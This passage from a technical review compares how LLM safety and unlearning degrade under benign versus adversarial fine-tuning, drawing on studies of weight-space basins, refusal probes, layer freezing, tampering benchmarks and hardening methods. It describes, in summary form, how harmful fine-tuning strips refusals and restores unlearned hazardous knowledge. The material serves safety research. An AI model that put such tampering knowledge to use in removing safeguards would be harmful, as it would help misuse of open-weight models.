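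Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared typical directions of weight change with the worst one, scoring safety on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests. For Qwen2.5-7B, they found with 99% confidence that a small amount of noise left the safety score unchanged in more than 90% of directions. They then searched for the most damaging direction and moved the weights comparable distances along it. In all three models they examined, safety collapsed at the smallest step they plotted.

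Under random steps, the safety basin was as wide as the basin for general language ability in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but much narrower in a Mistral model. On the worst direction, all three models looked equally bad. The separate-properties view predicts that models can differ on one test and not the other, but a ceiling effect would produce the same result, since every model had already lost everything at the first step.

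Actual fine-tuning fell between the two extremes. Chen and colleagues took three versions of Qwen2.5-7B and traced what happened to safety along the line from the original weights to each new version:

- A later official release, which they treat as trained on data similar to the original, behaved much like a random step.
- One pass over Alpaca gave a narrower and steeper basin.
- Ten training steps on harmful data made safety collapse quickly, while mathematics, programming and general knowledge stayed intact.

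The search found a direction that destroyed every ability at once. Harmful training is therefore close to the worst case for damage to safety specifically, which suits an attacker who wants a model that still works.

In *AsFT*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar asymmetry in Llama-2-7B. The model stayed safe when its weights moved far along the line from an unaligned model to the safety-trained one, but its safety fell sharply after small moves in the direction of harmful fine-tuning. The two directions were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of about 0.0006, so harmful fine-tuning was not simply the reverse of safety training.

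Chen and colleagues also have an argument against complete separation. They prove that, in a smoothed version of a model, the size of the basin under random steps limits the damage from any fine-tuning, including an attack. They expect wider basins to help against both benign and adversarial fine-tuning. But the proof does not cover the released model, and such a limit can be true but too loose to matter, like the factor of 8 billion above.

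### Benign updates are not random

There is good evidence that benign fine-tuning does not behave like the random step assumed in the illustration. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Secure LLM Fine-Tuning via Safety-Aware Probing*, fine-tuned Llama-2 on Alpaca and compared the direction that improved the model's performance on Alpaca with the direction that made harmful answers more likely and safe answers less likely. The cosine similarity between them exceeded 0.3 in many layers and at many stages of training, whereas two random directions among billions of weights would have a similarity of practically zero.

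In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on 20,000 mathematics problems and, separately, on 4,000 harmful examples. Neither set of weight changes was concentrated in the main directions of the original safety training. The main directions of the two sets overlapped with each other more than chance would predict, and more than those of the harmful changes overlapped with those of the original safety training. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that a model learns almost anything efficiently along certain directions, which useful and harmful training both use. Even a benign update that starts outside the sensitive directions may curve into them, as in Springer and colleagues' fourth-power result.

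Overlap changes the illustration considerably. If a benign step has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with B's most sensitive direction, its harm is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.09 \times 500.5 + 0.91 \times 0.5) \approx 23$$

This is about 45 times the harm of an average random step. Any step in A still causes a harm of 0.5, so the benign test now ranks B as less robust than A, as an attack would. The simplest version of the separate-properties argument therefore fails in this case.

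A more careful version survives, because the amount of overlap may differ between models. Let λ<sub>1</sub> be a model's largest sensitivity and *c* the cosine similarity between the benign step and that direction. When λ<sub>1</sub> dominates, the two kinds of harm are

$$h_{\text{benign}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_1 c^2, \qquad h_{\text{worst}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_1$$

A model D with λ<sub>1</sub> = 2,000 and *c* = 0.1 has a benign harm of about 10, less than half of B's 23, but a worst harm of 1,000, four times B's. A buyer who relied on the benign test would wrongly choose D over B.

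This case depends on whether *c* is determined mostly by the data or by the model. If the same data overlapped equally with the sensitive direction in every model, *c* would cancel out of the comparison, and both tests would rank the models the same way. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* offers some support for this possibility, since its ranking of risky benign examples carried over between Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, but two models of similar size are limited evidence.

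Overall similarity between weight changes also does not show how dangerous an update is. When Wang and colleagues compared short training runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the weight changes from two openly harmful datasets had a cosine similarity of only 0.26. One of those changes was slightly more similar to the change from ordinary benign data, at 0.29.

Harmful and benign datasets differ more clearly in what they teach the model to do. Llama-3.1-8B refused 98% of the requests in one harmful dataset before training and 1% afterward. For 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier method had picked for their resemblance to harmful data, refusals fell from 2% to 1%. Because the model rarely refuses ordinary requests to begin with, training on them can weaken refusals only indirectly, by changing weights that refusals also depend on.

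### Who controls the dose

Attackers can also increase the amount of harmful data until a protection fails. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this on six models from four families in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes its activity to the next. The researchers fine-tuned each model on harmful examples, then replaced the activity at one layer with that of the original model. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this replacement restored many of the refusals when made at about layer 15 to 17.

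This seemed to show which part of the model to protect, so they froze every layer up to that depth and fine-tuned again. With five harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B still refused almost as often as before. With 100 examples, refusals fell to nearly zero in all six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the depth at which refusals could be restored moved up to layers 27 and 28. Training had caused the same loss of refusals by changing the unfrozen layers.

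Lee and colleagues also mixed harmful examples into otherwise useful data. The frozen Llama model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests when 5% of the data was harmful, but only 8% to 14% when 15% was. Freezing therefore helps a company whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but not against an attacker who can add more.

Freezing still gave some protection. A separate safety classifier rated the frozen models' answers as less harmful than the unfrozen models' in all six cases. In OLMo-2-13B, the share of unsafe answers after 100 harmful examples was 23% to 63% with freezing and 89% to 95% without it. The experiment also used slightly contaminated data rather than benign data, so it is evidence about accidental and intentional training on harmful data more than about ordinary task training.

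### What each kind of data changes inside a model

If the two kinds of fine-tuning damage different parts of the refusal process, the difference should be visible in a model's internal activity. Leong, Cheng and colleagues looked for it in an early study, *No Two Devils Alike* (May 2024). They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten openly harmful examples and, separately, on the ten identity-shifting conversations from the 2023 experiments. The two attacks were similarly strong, each raising the model's average harmfulness from nearly 1 to about 4.5 on a 5-point scale.

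They divided refusal into three stages:

1. **Recognizing a harmful request.** They built probes, simple classifiers that separate harmful from harmless requests using the activity at one layer. In the starting model, the probes worked well from about layer 14 upward. After openly harmful training, their performance dropped sharply beyond layer 19. After identity-shifting training, it barely changed.
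2. **Beginning a refusal.** Both attacks made words such as "Sorry" less likely as the first word and words such as "Here" more likely, mainly through changes in the upper layers. The model's raw scores for refusal words fell by an average of 7.0 after openly harmful training and 3.9 after identity-shifting. Only openly harmful training also weakened these words through layers 18 to 23, roughly where the probes began to fail.
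3. **Completing the refusal.** The researchers supplied the opening of a refusal and let the model continue. Even with openings of up to 50 tokens, the attacked models gave about half as many unsafe answers as they did without one. The identity-shifting model was the worse of the two.

Leong and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning on openly harmful data disrupts the transmission of the harm signal inside the model, while fine-tuning on identity-shifting data does not, and that the two attacks therefore need different defenses. Because the identity-shifting conversations contain nothing harmful, the result may also apply to benign data. But both attacks were adversarial, and the study tested only one model and did not include ordinary task training.

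Later work disputes the finding about recognition. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* reports that adversarial fine-tuning has minimal impact on how models internally represent harmfulness. Lee and colleagues built probes on their six original models and applied them to the same models after training on 100 harmful examples. The probes still tended to score harmful requests above harmless ones, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.995 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, the scores had shifted as a group, so the original cutoff between "harmful" and "harmless" was at most 60% accurate in 49 of 72 tests. One of the two measures that Leong and colleagues used also depends on a cutoff, so a similar shift may account for part of the drop they saw.

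The survival of this signal is weaker evidence than it seems, because models evidently learn most of this distinction before any safety training. Lee and colleagues found that pretrained-only models separate the same requests almost as well as safety-trained ones, with an AUROC of 0.907 to 0.944 compared with 0.946 to 0.976.

Guo and colleagues studied benign fine-tuning in September 2026. They used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both as released and after extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fully fine-tuned every version on 100 ordinary Alpaca examples. The table gives the share of harmful answers to the 330 requests from the 2023 experiments.

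| Version | Llama-3.1-8B, before → after | Qwen2.5-7B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2% → 75.4% | 7.3% → 63.6% |
| 256 extra safety examples | 0% → 85.7% | 0% → 72.4% |
| 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% → 59.6% | 0% → 67.5% |

The training was harsh enough to lower scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 68.6% to 55.0% for the released Llama model and from 74.3% to 69.7% for Qwen. When the released Llama model was trained with LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, only 2.4% of its answers were harmful.

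To locate the damage, Guo and colleagues first measured the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix for each block of weights, which plays the role of λ<sub>1</sub> in the illustration. In one part of the final layer, benign fine-tuning multiplied it by 11.2 for refusals but by 1.2 for science questions. In the middle layers, refusals became less sensitive to changes in the weights. They then worked out which first word each layer's activity made most likely. Words that begin a refusal still gained strength in the later layers, but words that begin a helpful answer gained more and overtook them.

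Finally, Guo and colleagues replaced the tuned model's final-layer activity with that of the safety-trained version, which restored 96.9% of the original margin of refusal words over compliant ones. The model computes its next word directly from that activity, so the replacement should restore nearly everything wherever the damage is. Lee and colleagues use the same replacement as the ceiling for their measurements. The pattern across layers is more informative. The effect grew with depth and became dominant only at the final layer, whereas Lee and colleagues could restore many of Llama-3.1-8B's refusals from the middle of the model after harmful training. This hints at a real difference between the two kinds of damage, although Guo and colleagues replaced the activity at a single position in the text and Lee and colleagues replaced it throughout the answer.

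Guo and colleagues also tested whether benign data has to resemble harmful data to damage safety. They fine-tuned the released Llama model on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, which they selected by two methods. Afterwards, 52.7% of the model's answers were harmful under the first method and 66.7% under the second, compared with 76.2% after training on random examples. They conclude that conflicting gradients are sufficient to break safety but not necessary. This is some of the better evidence for separate properties, because it means that benign data can do severe damage without imitating an attack. However, the 23.5-point gap between the first method and random selection shows that resemblance makes the damage worse.

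Another of their results weakens the case for a link between worst-direction sensitivity and benign robustness. Extra safety training lowered the largest eigenvalues about a hundredfold in most layers. If benign damage depended mainly on λ<sub>1</sub>, the model trained on 10,000 extra examples should have been far more robust than the released model. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, it gave harmful answers 59.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the released model. After Dolly, the rates were 64.5% and 66.9%. The eigenvalues may be poor predictors this far from the starting weights. A model that refuses with near certainty has very small gradients at those weights, and these are of little use for predicting its behavior once training has moved it away.

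The damage also seems easier to reverse after benign training than after adversarial training. Guo and colleagues used a fixed refusal opening, which cut harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the Llama model with 10,000 extra examples and from 85.7% to 34.9% in the one with 256. In Leong and colleagues' study, the attacked models still gave about half as many unsafe answers as before, even with much longer openings. But the two studies used different models, requests and judges, and the amount of earlier safety training clearly matters too.

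Neither paper alone fully compares ordinary task training with an open attack, because Leong and colleagues ran no ordinary tasks and Guo and colleagues ran no harmful training. A proper comparison would require training copies of one model on each kind of data until they were equally harmful, then applying the same probes and replacements to both. If the mechanisms are separate, results across many models should also cluster by the kind of data. A model's score under one harmful dataset should then predict its score under another harmful dataset better than it predicts its score after ordinary training.

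## Do models that withstand one kind of fine-tuning withstand the other?

Two studies have put many models through both kinds of fine-tuning. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested 65 versions of one model trained to forget hazardous biology, and nine models trained to refuse. Hossain and colleagues tested 21 models from three families with their benchmark, TamperBench. In the 65 versions, benign fine-tuning behaved more like a prompt-based attack than like adversarial fine-tuning, which supports the view that the two kinds of robustness are separate. TamperBench's adversarial scores are too close together to confirm or contradict this.

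### Sixty-five versions of one model

Che and colleagues' main experiment tests unlearning, which is training meant to remove a body of knowledge from a model. Refusal training, by contrast, leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model to withhold it. The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved the model at eight evenly spaced points in each method's training. They also included one version released by another team, for a total of 65 models.

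The test of remaining knowledge was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. The original model answered 70% of them correctly, and guessing would score about 25%. An attack is more successful the more it raises an unlearned model's score.

A model can also fail this test because the training has ruined it. Che and colleagues therefore gave each unlearned version *M*′ of the original model *M* an unlearning score, which rewards lost hazardous knowledge and penalizes lost general ability:

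$$S(M') = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{W(M) - 0.25}$$

Here *W* is the WMDP-Bio score and *U* is a weighted average of three tests of general ability. Representation rerouting lowered *W* from 0.70 to 0.26 and *U* by only 0.01, so its score is (0.44 − 0.01)/0.45, or 0.96. TAR, another method, removed almost as much knowledge but lowered *U* by 0.38, so its score is 0.09. Models trained with TAR had trouble writing fluent text.

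Each version then underwent 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and two of these used the model's gradients to find effective wording. Two others disturbed the model's internal activity, and one pruned the 15% of weights that mattered least. The last three were benign LoRA fine-tuning, adversarial LoRA fine-tuning and adversarial full fine-tuning. The table shows WMDP-Bio scores for each method's best version.

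| Unlearning method | Before attack | After best prompt attack | After best attack on the model itself | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representation rerouting | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| ELM | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| PB&J | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| RMU | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| RepNoise | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| RMU with adversarial training | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
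| Gradient difference | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| TAR | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Only TAR held up against attacks on the model itself, and it did so at the cost of most of the model's usefulness.

### Why few components do not mean one weakness

To find out how far the attacks exploit the same weaknesses, Che and colleagues ran a principal component analysis. They built a table with a row for each of the 65 versions and a column for each of the 11 attacks. Each cell *A*<sub>*ij*</sub> held the rise in version *i*'s WMDP-Bio score under attack *j*. They subtracted each column's average and multiplied each row by the square root of its unlearning score *s*<sub>*i*</sub>, so that ruined models counted for less. The first component is the weighted combination of attacks along which the versions differ most:

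$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1}\ \sum_{i=1}^{65} s_i \Big( \sum_{j=1}^{11} (A_{ij} - \bar{A}_j)\, v_j \Big)^2$$

The second component does the same for the variation that remains, and so on. If each version's response to every attack were proportional to a single sensitivity, one component would explain all the variation. If all 11 responses were unrelated and equally variable, three components would explain about 27% of it.

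Three components explained 89% of the variation, and Che and colleagues infer that different attacks exploit models through related mechanisms. That inference is sound for some of the attacks, but it doesn't establish that models robust to benign fine-tuning also tend to be robust to adversarial fine-tuning.

Suppose each model has two unrelated traits, *p* and *q*, with the same variance across models. Suppose also that the rise under nine of the attacks, including benign fine-tuning, equals *p*, and the rise under the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks equals *q*. Two components then explain all the variation, and the first alone explains 9/11, or 82%, even though a model's benign fine-tuning result is no help in predicting its adversarial one.

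The percentages also depend on how much each attack's results vary. Suppose *q* has five times the standard deviation of *p*, and so 25 times the variance. The two adversarial attacks then contribute 50 units of variance and the other nine contribute 9. The first component explains 85% of the variance and consists entirely of adversarial fine-tuning. Something similar may have happened in the real data, because Che and colleagues describe centering the columns but not rescaling them to equal variance. In the table above, prompt attacks raised scores by between 1 and 14 points, whereas attacks on the model itself raised them by between 8 and 47.

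The make-up of the components is therefore more informative than their number. The first component separated the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the other nine attacks, which included benign fine-tuning. The two-trait example would produce roughly this pattern.

### Which attacks resemble each other

A cluster analysis gave a similar result. It starts with every attack on its own, joins the two whose results are most strongly correlated across the 65 versions, and keeps joining the most similar groups until one remains. The analysis grouped benign fine-tuning and pruning with the prompt attacks that don't use gradients, while adversarial fine-tuning stood apart.

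The separate-properties view also predicts that results under different adversarial attacks will correlate, but the evidence for this is weaker. Adversarial LoRA and adversarial full fine-tuning were less similar to each other than prompt attacks were to attacks on internal activity. The five prompt attacks correlated with one another at 0.78 to 0.97, but correlations involving attacks on the model itself varied more and were generally weaker. So adversarial robustness may not be a single property either.

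Damage from benign fine-tuning tracked the damage from prompt attacks, including a proprietary attack that the UK AI Security Institute ran and kept secret from the researchers who had built the defenses. Adversarial fine-tuning tracked prompt attacks less closely but gave a cautious upper estimate of their damage. The stronger of the LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks did at least as much damage as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 versions, and at least as much as the institute's attack on 60.

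In the table, RMU and representation rerouting both lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 0.26, but their ranking reversed between prompt attacks and tampering with the model itself. Prompt attacks raised the score by 8 points for RMU and 2 for representation rerouting, while tampering raised it by 31 and 40. A developer who tested only with prompts would pick representation rerouting, which did worse under tampering. Across all eight methods, the rank correlation between the score increases from prompt attacks and from tampering, computed here from the published scores, is about 0.3, or about 0.1 without the two methods that ruined the model. Prompt attacks are only a stand-in for benign fine-tuning, though. Even if robustness to them correlated with robustness to both benign and adversarial fine-tuning, those two need not correlate with each other.

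### How strong the benign test was

The grouping of benign fine-tuning with prompt attacks is based on a single, mild benign setting. During unlearning, Che and colleagues also trained each model on up to 1,600 passages from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, to preserve its ordinary abilities. They then used 400 WikiText passages for the benign fine-tuning. A model that has just been trained on such text has little left to learn from it, so its weights would barely need to change. Fine-tuning on customer-service conversations or computer code might have grouped quite differently.

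Four of the eight adversarial settings used hazardous biology papers, and the other four used biology papers with no hazardous content. Those four still count as adversarial because their purpose was to recover the forgotten knowledge, but including them makes the comparison partly one between biology and general text, rather than between harmful and harmless data.

One weight update on 64 passages of harmless biology raised the WMDP-Bio score by more than 25 points for six of the eight unlearning methods. This is evidence that harmless data can do severe damage quickly. It also suggests that the subject of a benign dataset matters a great deal for unlearned models. A biology company could restore hazardous knowledge by accident much more easily than a hotel could, and a benign test on WikiText would give the biology company false reassurance.

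In the adversarial results, when an attack restores nearly all the lost knowledge, the rise in the score measures how much knowledge unlearning had removed. ELM's best version recovered fully, rising 47 points from 0.24 to 0.71. A version saved earlier in training might have started at 0.50 and also returned to 0.70. Its 20-point rise would make it look more than twice as robust, although neither version resisted at all. Some of the distance between adversarial fine-tuning and the milder attacks may therefore come from this ceiling on recovery. Weighting by the unlearning score reduces the problem by giving early versions less influence, but it also nearly removes TAR, the only method that resisted adversarial fine-tuning.

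The 65 versions are also not independent cases. Eight versions from one training run have a lot in common, and all 65 descend from the same starting model. Che and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat their *p* values as formal tests. They also warn that other models may behave differently. The results are best read as a detailed comparison of eight ways to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct for unlearning.

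### Nine models trained to refuse

The same researchers repeated the analysis on models whose safety depends on refusal, the more usual case. They used nine existing versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct: the original, seven that other developers had trained to refuse harmful requests (several of them specifically to resist attack), and an "uncensored" version trained to comply with everything. Benign fine-tuning used 64 ordinary chatbot conversations, and adversarial fine-tuning used 16 or 64 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The researchers scored the answers with StrongREJECT.

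Three components explained 96% of the variation, and every attack had a positive weight in the first, so models that weakened more under one attack tended to weaken more under the others. This is the study's best support for a single underlying sensitivity. It concerns refusals, whereas the evidence for separate sensitivities comes from unlearning. Both results could be right if hidden knowledge and trained refusals fail in different ways.

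However, nine models are very few for this kind of analysis. After centering, they can differ along at most eight independent directions, so the top three components would explain at least 38% of the variation whatever the data.

The uncensored model could also produce the pattern almost by itself. It already complies with harmful requests, so no attack can raise its compliance much. For example, if benign fine-tuning raised compliance by 0.1 or 0.3 in eight refusing models, adversarial fine-tuning raised it by 0.5 or 0.7, and each of the four combinations occurred twice, the correlation between the two rises would be zero. Adding a ninth model with no rise in either case would bring the correlation to 0.50. A reader would need to see the analysis without the uncensored model before concluding much about the other eight. With only nine points, Che and colleagues decline to draw strong conclusions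 about whether the success of tampering attacks is correlated with that of prompt attacks.

### Twenty-one models and nine attacks

TamperBench covers more varied models. Hossain and colleagues tested Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Eight are pretrained-only, and eight are their post-trained counterparts, which were trained further to follow instructions and, in some cases, to be safe. The other five are hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so their results are better evidence of whether hardening works than of how released models differ.

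Two of the nine attacks fine-tune the model on benign text from a collection of books, one with LoRA and one with full fine-tuning. Six are adversarial. Two of these use openly harmful data, one with each training method, and a third uses the same data in French. The other three are kinds of "jailbreak-tuning", which combines harmful examples with wording typical of jailbreak prompts. The ninth disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt and involves no training.

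In the current version of the benchmark, every fine-tuning attack uses 1,350 examples, whether the data is harmless or harmful. The search makes 40 attempts with each dataset, over the same range of learning rates and training lengths. This makes the comparison fairer than the one in Che and colleagues' study.

The utility limit is imprecise because the researchers measured general ability on only 140 MMLU-Pro questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered about 44% of them correctly, and an attacked version could lose about six correct answers and stay within the limit. A score on 140 questions has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, roughly the size of the permitted loss, so chance may decide whether some of the most harmful runs qualify.

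### A range too narrow to rank models

Hossain and colleagues report no correlation between models' benign and malicious scores. All 21 models had a worst-case score above 0.74 out of 1, and the larger undefended models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, averaged between 0.82 and 0.85 across the malicious attacks. A correlation among these larger models would be very hard to detect because their malicious scores are so close together.

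An illustration shows why. Six scores spread evenly from 0.82 to 0.85 have a standard deviation of about 0.011. Suppose that repeating the whole search would typically shift each score by 0.008, because of the random order of the training data, the settings the search happened to try and the judge's inconsistencies. The share of the observed variance that reflects real differences between models is then

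$$\rho = \frac{0.011^2 - 0.008^2}{0.011^2} \approx 0.5$$

Noise in one variable multiplies the expected correlation by √ρ, here about 0.7. Even if benign and adversarial robustness were perfectly correlated and the benign scores contained no noise, the study would find a correlation of only about 0.7. A true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.35. With six models, a correlation has to exceed 0.81 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so even a perfect relationship would usually fail the test.

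Someone who holds the shared-weakness view would expect this ceiling, but the ceiling also prevents the benchmark from supporting that view. TamperBench's search includes runs of 16 weight updates and runs of 1,024, so comparing models after the shortest runs might separate models that have similar worst-case scores.

The text of an earlier version of the study gives averages for benign fine-tuning for some of the 8-billion-parameter models, which allows a small comparison. That version used a smaller amount of harmful data, such as 64 examples in the LoRA attack and datasets that were only 2% harmful in the jailbreak-tuning attacks. The last column of the table comes from the current version, and its scores are calculated here from the components the judge rated.

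| Model | Benign average, earlier version | Malicious average, earlier version | Malicious average, current version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.34 | 0.74 | About 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.70 | About 0.84 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.41 to 0.62 | 0.77 | About 0.85 |

In the earlier version, Qwen3-8B was the least harmful of the three models after benign fine-tuning, but Llama-3-8B-Base was the least harmful after malicious attacks. Such a reversal would be evidence against a single sensitivity to both kinds of fine-tuning. But Hossain and colleagues cautioned that the differences under malicious attack were small and possibly not statistically significant, and in the current version Qwen3-8B has the lowest average harmfulness under malicious attack too. Llama-3-8B-Base is also only pretrained, so it has no safety training to lose. The only two safety-trained models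 in the table rank the same way in every column, although they differ by just 0.03 under attack.

The benign scores differ much more than the malicious ones. Qwen3-8B's advantage over the Llama models on the benign average was at least 0.07 and could have been as much as 0.28. A company choosing a model to adapt for ordinary work would therefore have good reason to prefer Qwen3-8B, while someone worried about deliberate misuse would have almost no reason to prefer it.

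### Size and post-training

Adding the smaller models widens the range but introduces a different problem. StrongREJECT's judge records whether an answer is a refusal, then rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. If *R* is the share of refusals and *S* and *C* are the average ratings, a model's score is roughly

$$H \approx (1 - R) \times \frac{S + C - 2}{8}$$

A model can get a low score by refusing or by writing vague, unconvincing answers. After the malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base scored 0.76 on average and Qwen3-8B-Base scored 0.84. Their refusal rates were almost the same, at 12% and 10%, and this difference accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.08 gap in scores. Most of the rest comes from the smaller model's poorer writing.

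The same limitation would lower a small model's score after benign fine-tuning. Across models of very different sizes, benign and malicious scores could rise together simply because larger models write better answers once they comply. A developer couldn't tell from such a correlation whether refusals survive. The comparison needs either models of similar ability or refusal rates instead of the combined score.

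Differences in how harmful models are before fine-tuning create a similar risk, because TamperBench reports a model's harmfulness after fine-tuning rather than the increase. In the earlier version of the study, Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.65 before any attack and 0.89 in the worst case. A model that starts this high is likely to score badly on both tests, even if fine-tuning changes it very little.

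Post-training had opposite effects in the two larger families. The table shows malicious averages from a small scoring model that Hossain and colleagues ran alongside their main judge. Its scores are somewhat lower than the main judge's, but the effects are in the same directions.

| Family and size | Pretrained-only | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 0.72 | 0.68 |
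| Qwen3, 4 billion | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3, 1 billion | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Skill at following instructions explains much of why Qwen3's safety training seems to last and Llama's seems to backfire. The score depends on how specific and convincing a model's answers are as well as on whether it refuses. At 4 billion parameters, post-trained Qwen3 did refuse more often after attack, 15% of the time compared with 9% for the pretrained-only model. At 8 billion, the two refused almost equally often, and the post-trained model scored as less harmful mainly because its answers were less specific and less convincing. Both versions of Llama-3-8B refused 10% of requests, and the post-trained one wrote slightly better answers. In the earlier version of the study, post-trained Qwen3 models were less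 harmful than their pretrained-only counterparts under nearly all of the attacks. This consistency fits a shared cause, but that cause could be writing quality.

### A benign score chosen for harm

TamperBench's benign scores, like its malicious ones, come from whichever setting produced the most harmful model within the utility limit. They therefore do not show what usually happens to a well-meaning customer. A company would choose its settings by how well the model does the company's task, and it would rarely train a chatbot on passages from books. In the notation used earlier, the benign score is closer to the worst case *A*(*M*), with the attacker restricted to harmless data, than to the average rise *B*(*M*).

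The choice can change which model looks better. Suppose one model's harmfulness averages 0.15 over all the settings a user might try, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and another's averages 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05. A typical user does better with the first model. But if the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 40 random tries will average about 2.16 standard deviations above the mean. That is 0.37 for the first model and 0.31 for the second, so the benchmark would rank the second as more robust.

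Taking the maximum in both tests probably also makes them look more alike than they are in practice. For example, a model that is unusually sensitive to high learning rates would do badly on both, even though a careful company would never use such settings. Even a strong correlation between TamperBench's benign and malicious scores would therefore not show whether the models that withstand ordinary customer training also withstand an attack.

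## Does hardening against one carry over to the other?

Comparing different models can show whether the two kinds of robustness go together, but finding out whether improving one improves the other requires testing the same model with and without hardening. Hossain and colleagues ran these tests on the largest scale. Their main comparison included five released versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and they also applied seven hardening methods themselves to each of three models. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced one of those methods, TAR, and *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) later retested it.

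The table sorts the main results by the threat each method was designed to resist and the kind of data in the test.

| Intended threat | Result on harmless data | Result on harmful data |
|---|---|---|
| Benign fine-tuning | RSN-Tune: no improvement found | RSN-Tune: average harmfulness within 0.04 of the original |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | TAR: held on economics texts, largely failed on another harmless dataset | TAR: partial resistance, with a large loss of ability. Booster: helped only against a weak attack |
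| Altered prompts or internal activity | CRL: average harmfulness fell from 0.35 to 0.26 | CRL: 0.85 with or without it |

The top row is the least informative. RSN-Tune finds neurons that are consistently active on harmful requests, leaves out those that the model also needs for general tasks, and trains the rest to produce refusals. Hossain and colleagues found no evidence that this protects a model from benign fine-tuning, using either their own code or the developers', so RSN-Tune cannot show whether such protection would carry over to adversarial fine-tuning. The recovery examples that Qi, Panda and colleagues added to Llama-2's safety training are more informative. They nearly eliminated the damage from training on summaries but prevented well under half of the damage from 100 harmful examples, so the benefit carried over but was much smaller.

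### A gain on benign data that nearly vanishes under attack

Contrastive representation learning, or CRL, changes how a model represents requests internally. It uses a triplet loss, which compares three examples at a time. In its standard form, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\ d(a, p) - d(a, n) + m\big)$$

where *a* and *p* are the model's internal activity on two examples that should look alike, *n* is its activity on one that should look different, *d* is the distance between them and *m* is a margin. Training pulls *a* toward *p* and pushes it away from *n*. CRL uses this to gather the representations of harmful requests close together, so that the model has too little information to write a detailed answer to any one of them. Its developers intended it for attacks that alter the prompt or the prompt's internal representation, which leave the weights unchanged.

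CRL is the clearest case of hardening that helps against benign fine-tuning but not against malicious fine-tuning. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, it lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harmfulness after benign fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL, and the worst case fell only from 0.88 to 0.87. When the researchers applied CRL themselves to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, average harmfulness after malicious attacks again stayed within 0.04 of the original.

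However, the result depends partly on the judge. Hossain and colleagues also ran a second scoring model, which gave a malicious average of 0.70 with CRL and 0.76 without it. This scorer learned to imitate scores from the kind of rubric the main judge applies directly, so the main judge probably deserves more weight. Little safety seems to have survived either way, since the CRL model refused about as rarely as the original after malicious attacks. If CRL did reduce harmfulness, it made the answers less specific or less convincing.

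Would a single sensitivity have predicted a visible improvement under attack? Take the curve that illustrated the shared-weakness view, with *s* for sensitivity and δ for dose, but lower its ceiling to 0.9, the highest score that any unhardened model of similar size reached:

$$H = 0.9\,\big(1 - e^{-s\delta}\big)$$

The fall from 0.35 to 0.26 on benign data then corresponds to a 31% reduction in *s*. The same reduction would lower the malicious average from 0.85 to 0.78. That average did not fall under the main judge, but it fell by 0.06 under the second, close to the 0.07 that a single sensitivity predicts. A lower ceiling would make the predicted fall smaller. This curve is only a rough guide, since it ignores how harmful the models were at the start and treats an average over several attacks as one attack. But it shows that CRL is weaker evidence for two separate properties than the averages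 of 0.26 and 0.85 suggest.

### Training against simulated attacks

TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, takes adversarial fine-tuning as its target. Tamirisa and colleagues applied it mainly to hazardous knowledge. They first trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to turn its internal activity on hazardous text into random noise. Then they repeated the following cycle 750 times:

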